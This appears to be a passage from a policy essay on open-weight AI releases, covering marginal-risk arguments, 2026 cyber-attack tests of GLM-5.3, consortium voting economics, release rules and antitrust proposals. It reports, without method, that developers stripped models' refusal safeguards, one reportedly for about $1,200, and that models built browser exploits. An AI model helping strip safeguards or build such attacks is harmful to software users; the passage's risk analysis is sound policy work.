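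B and H include only what a release adds to the models already available. If people can already download an equally capable model, another release changes little. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* applied this reasoning to the model Inkling. The company removed the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, then tested its capabilities. Four outside organisations also examined the model. Thinking Machines concluded that publishing it was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

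That is reasonable for one release, but the standard loosens as open models become more dangerous. If each of ten releases were 5% more dangerous than the last, every developer could call its own contribution small, yet the danger would rise by 63%. Thinking Machines says that avoiding advances in the most dangerous abilities is important but not enough, and that it hasn't yet settled what evidence should justify each step towards open weights.

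### The 2026 dispute over harm

*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) summarises tests of GLM-5.3 that Anthropic published on 29 September, when anyone could already download the model. GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on a known flaw in part of the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public as too dangerous. In a second test, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4% of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%. The previous GLM model had scored zero on that test.

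With so few successes, the differences between the two models could be due to chance. An Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 examine a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read a visitor's files. Vonk adds that removing the model's safeguards cost about $1,200.

Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, so it gains if customers think open models are dangerous. But outsiders can check Anthropic's results because the weights are public. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had given a similar warning in August in response to GLM-5.3's launch.

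In an earlier test, in July, American and British government institutes found that Kimi K3 could not run code of its choice on any of 41 targets, while the best closed models averaged 20 with their safeguards off. This was good evidence that K3 was less dangerous than some feared, but weak evidence about GLM-5.3, which arrived a month later and was much better at such attacks in Z.ai's own tests.

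Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the July letter from supporters of open models, concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because developers lose control of them and altered copies are hard to trace. But it argues that defenders need models as good as the attackers', that closed models create a few single points of failure, and that AI's benefits should not be "concentrated in a few hands". Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers the risk of concentrated power the clearest argument for open models, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk…* (2026).

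The signatories asked governments for more computing power for startups and researchers, and for shared data and tests. They opposed "premature restrictions" but didn't say which test results would make a model too dangerous to publish. Many of them also have a commercial interest because they build, host or use open models. Constantin observes that the largest companies missing from the original list would gain most from a crackdown.

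The two sides also disagree about whether open models are worth testing. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, objects to excluding open models from the American review. He would ban models that fail and enforce the ban through the large cloud companies and sites such as Hugging Face. That would keep a dangerous model away from most ordinary users, but determined attackers could get a copy abroad, so he also calls for cooperation with China.

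The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* objects that altered versions of a model could make a government test obsolete within days. It adds that users might still trust the approval, and that the cost of testing would favour large companies. Testers can partly address the first objection by altering the model themselves, as Thinking Machines did. But they can't anticipate every later improvement, so a model that passes narrowly might become too dangerous within months.

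Lambert, who favours open models, wrote in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* in August that Z.ai's precautions on its own service would barely matter once the weights were public. He thought somebody else would publish such a model if Z.ai didn't. He wanted governments or groups of companies to prepare the world's software for stronger attacks.

Lambert (2026) returned to the question on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, after disclosures of serious flaws in widely used software, including PHP and GitLab. He wrote that the cyber risks of AI had started to materialise, but he regarded reports of overstretched security teams as a sign that people were responding as they should. The Next Web reported that researchers used models from OpenAI and Google to find the PHP flaws, so the disclosures are weak evidence against open models in particular.

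GLM-5.3 appeared about four months after Anthropic described Mythos Preview, so keeping a model closed gave defenders only months to prepare. That time is still valuable if they use it to repair software. The evidence from 2026 justifies testing altered copies before release and giving defenders early access, but it does not show that all strong open models do more harm than good.

### How consortium members would vote

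A consortium's members would have to vote on when to release a model. Suppose fifty companies finish a model better than any free one. Forty-nine of them would each gain $3 million by keeping it private for another year, because competitors outside the group wouldn't have it. The fiftieth sells chips and would lose $200 million in sales. With one vote each, the members would keep the model private by 49 votes to 1, although the fifty companies together would lose $53 million.

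The chip company could offer 25 members $4 million each, or $100 million in total, to change their votes. Allocating votes in proportion to dues would also help, but a company that paid more than half the dues would control the project. Neither solution gives a say to the hospitals that would have used the model for free, or to the people whom attackers might harm with it. If most members were hosts or chip sellers, the same voting rule could lead the project to release the model too early.

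A member might also defect by improving the model privately and selling a closed version. For example, it might spend $100 million on extra training and earn $300 million before others caught up. This could be harmless if the member started after the public release, since members of the SNP Consortium also built competing products from a shared map. It would be more damaging if the member started before the release and then voted to delay everyone else's access.

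Expulsion would be a weak punishment because the member would save its $40 million annual dues and could still download the next public model. The consortium could instead require a deposit that members lose if they break the rules. If it caught nine out of ten breaches, the deposit would have to exceed $222 million to deter a breach worth $200 million to the member, and few companies would agree to that.

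A cheaper option would be for a trustee to hold the weights until the public release, while members used the model through a monitored service. Thinking Machines' Tinker already lets customers customise models without receiving the weights, and the company can withdraw access. This arrangement would prevent members from leaving with the weights, though they could still misuse what they learned.

### What a binding release rule would need

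Members would find it easier to agree on a release rule before training, when none of them knows how strong the model will be. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness based on demonstrated safety, rather than a single choice between full release and none. For each tier, the consortium would have to specify the tests, which altered versions of the model to test, and what result would stop a release.

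The quality of the tests matters as much as the pass mark. Suppose a release would bring the public $300 million in benefits, but a dangerous model would cause $10 billion of harm. The release is worthwhile only if the chance that the model is dangerous is below 3%. Suppose also that one model in ten is dangerous, and that the tests wrongly fail 10% of safe models. If the tests catch 90% of dangerous models, 1.2% of the models that pass are dangerous, so the consortium should publish a model that passes. If they catch only half, the share rises to 5.8%, and the consortium should not publish a model on the strength of a pass alone.

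The testers also need the power to block a release and enough staff to finish on time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises an American proposal for lacking both. Under that proposal, the government's testing centre, CAISI, would have to evaluate models before release but couldn't block their release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed the deadline. A consortium should hold the weights until the tests are complete, because it can't recall them once they are released. But then members who wanted a delay could get one by underfunding the testers, so the budget would have to be set aside in advance.

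Members also mustn't profit when a model fails the tests. If only they could use a failed model, they could gain an advantage over outsiders and would have reason to hope for failure. The rule could require the consortium to offer outsiders the model through a monitored service on the same terms as members, or to stop all commercial use if even monitored access was too dangerous.

Suppose each month of delay in releasing a model costs the public $20 million in lost benefits. Immediate release would cause $200 million of harm, but each two months of delay would halve that harm by giving defenders time to repair their software. The public's total loss would be lowest with a delay of about three and a half months. In the earlier example, members needed 4.8 months of early access to make their dues worthwhile, so they might exaggerate a safety concern to get the extra time. An outside board should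 therefore set the release date.

Competing companies might worry that an agreement to hold back a model would break antitrust law. Lawfare explains that American courts automatically condemn price-fixing and dividing markets, but weigh the benefits and harms of most other agreements. A delay tied to published safety tests would be easier to defend than one that members could extend at will.

### The safe-harbour proposal

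Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, published in October 2026, proposes using antitrust law to encourage open releases. The leading American AI companies want Congress to protect them from antitrust cases when they cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. The proposal would grant this protection, known as a safe harbour, to companies that promise to publish capable open models on a predictable schedule. Each model would have to pass an independent risk evaluation before release.

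The proposal deals with both effects that developers ignore. Legal protection gives them a reason to publish, and the evaluation should stop the most dangerous releases. A schedule would also help users, because American open releases have been irregular and hard to plan around. The government wouldn't have to pay for training, since the companies would already have built the models for their own businesses.

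A company would accept only if the protection were worth more than the sales it lost by publishing. In Qiu and colleagues' terms, losing the safe harbour is a penalty for staying closed, and the penalty must be larger for more capable models. Companies would therefore want to publish the weakest models that qualified. For the agreement to add anything, its rules would have to define "capable" relative to the best open models at the time, which Chinese developers would keep improving outside the agreement. Companies would also have to know whether they would keep their protection if a model failed its evaluation. If they kept it with no further duty, they would have a reason to submit models that were likely to fail.

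### The House report on Chinese open models

On 20 November, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open models. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, covered it in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples, and said companies choose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. They called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

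Such a ban would make an American consortium's model more valuable by removing some of its free competitors. In the earlier example, free models already provided $80 million of each firm's $100 million benefit, so a consortium's model added only $20 million. If the best free American model provided $60 million, a firm that could no longer use Chinese models would gain $40 million from the consortium's model. If the ban affected ten of the fifty firms, their joint gain would rise from $1 billion to $1.2 billion, far below the $2 billion cost. The programme would break even only if the ban affected all fifty. Amazon's Ergo, released eleven days after the report, has since narrowed the gap between American and Chinese open models, so the real increase in value would probably be smaller.
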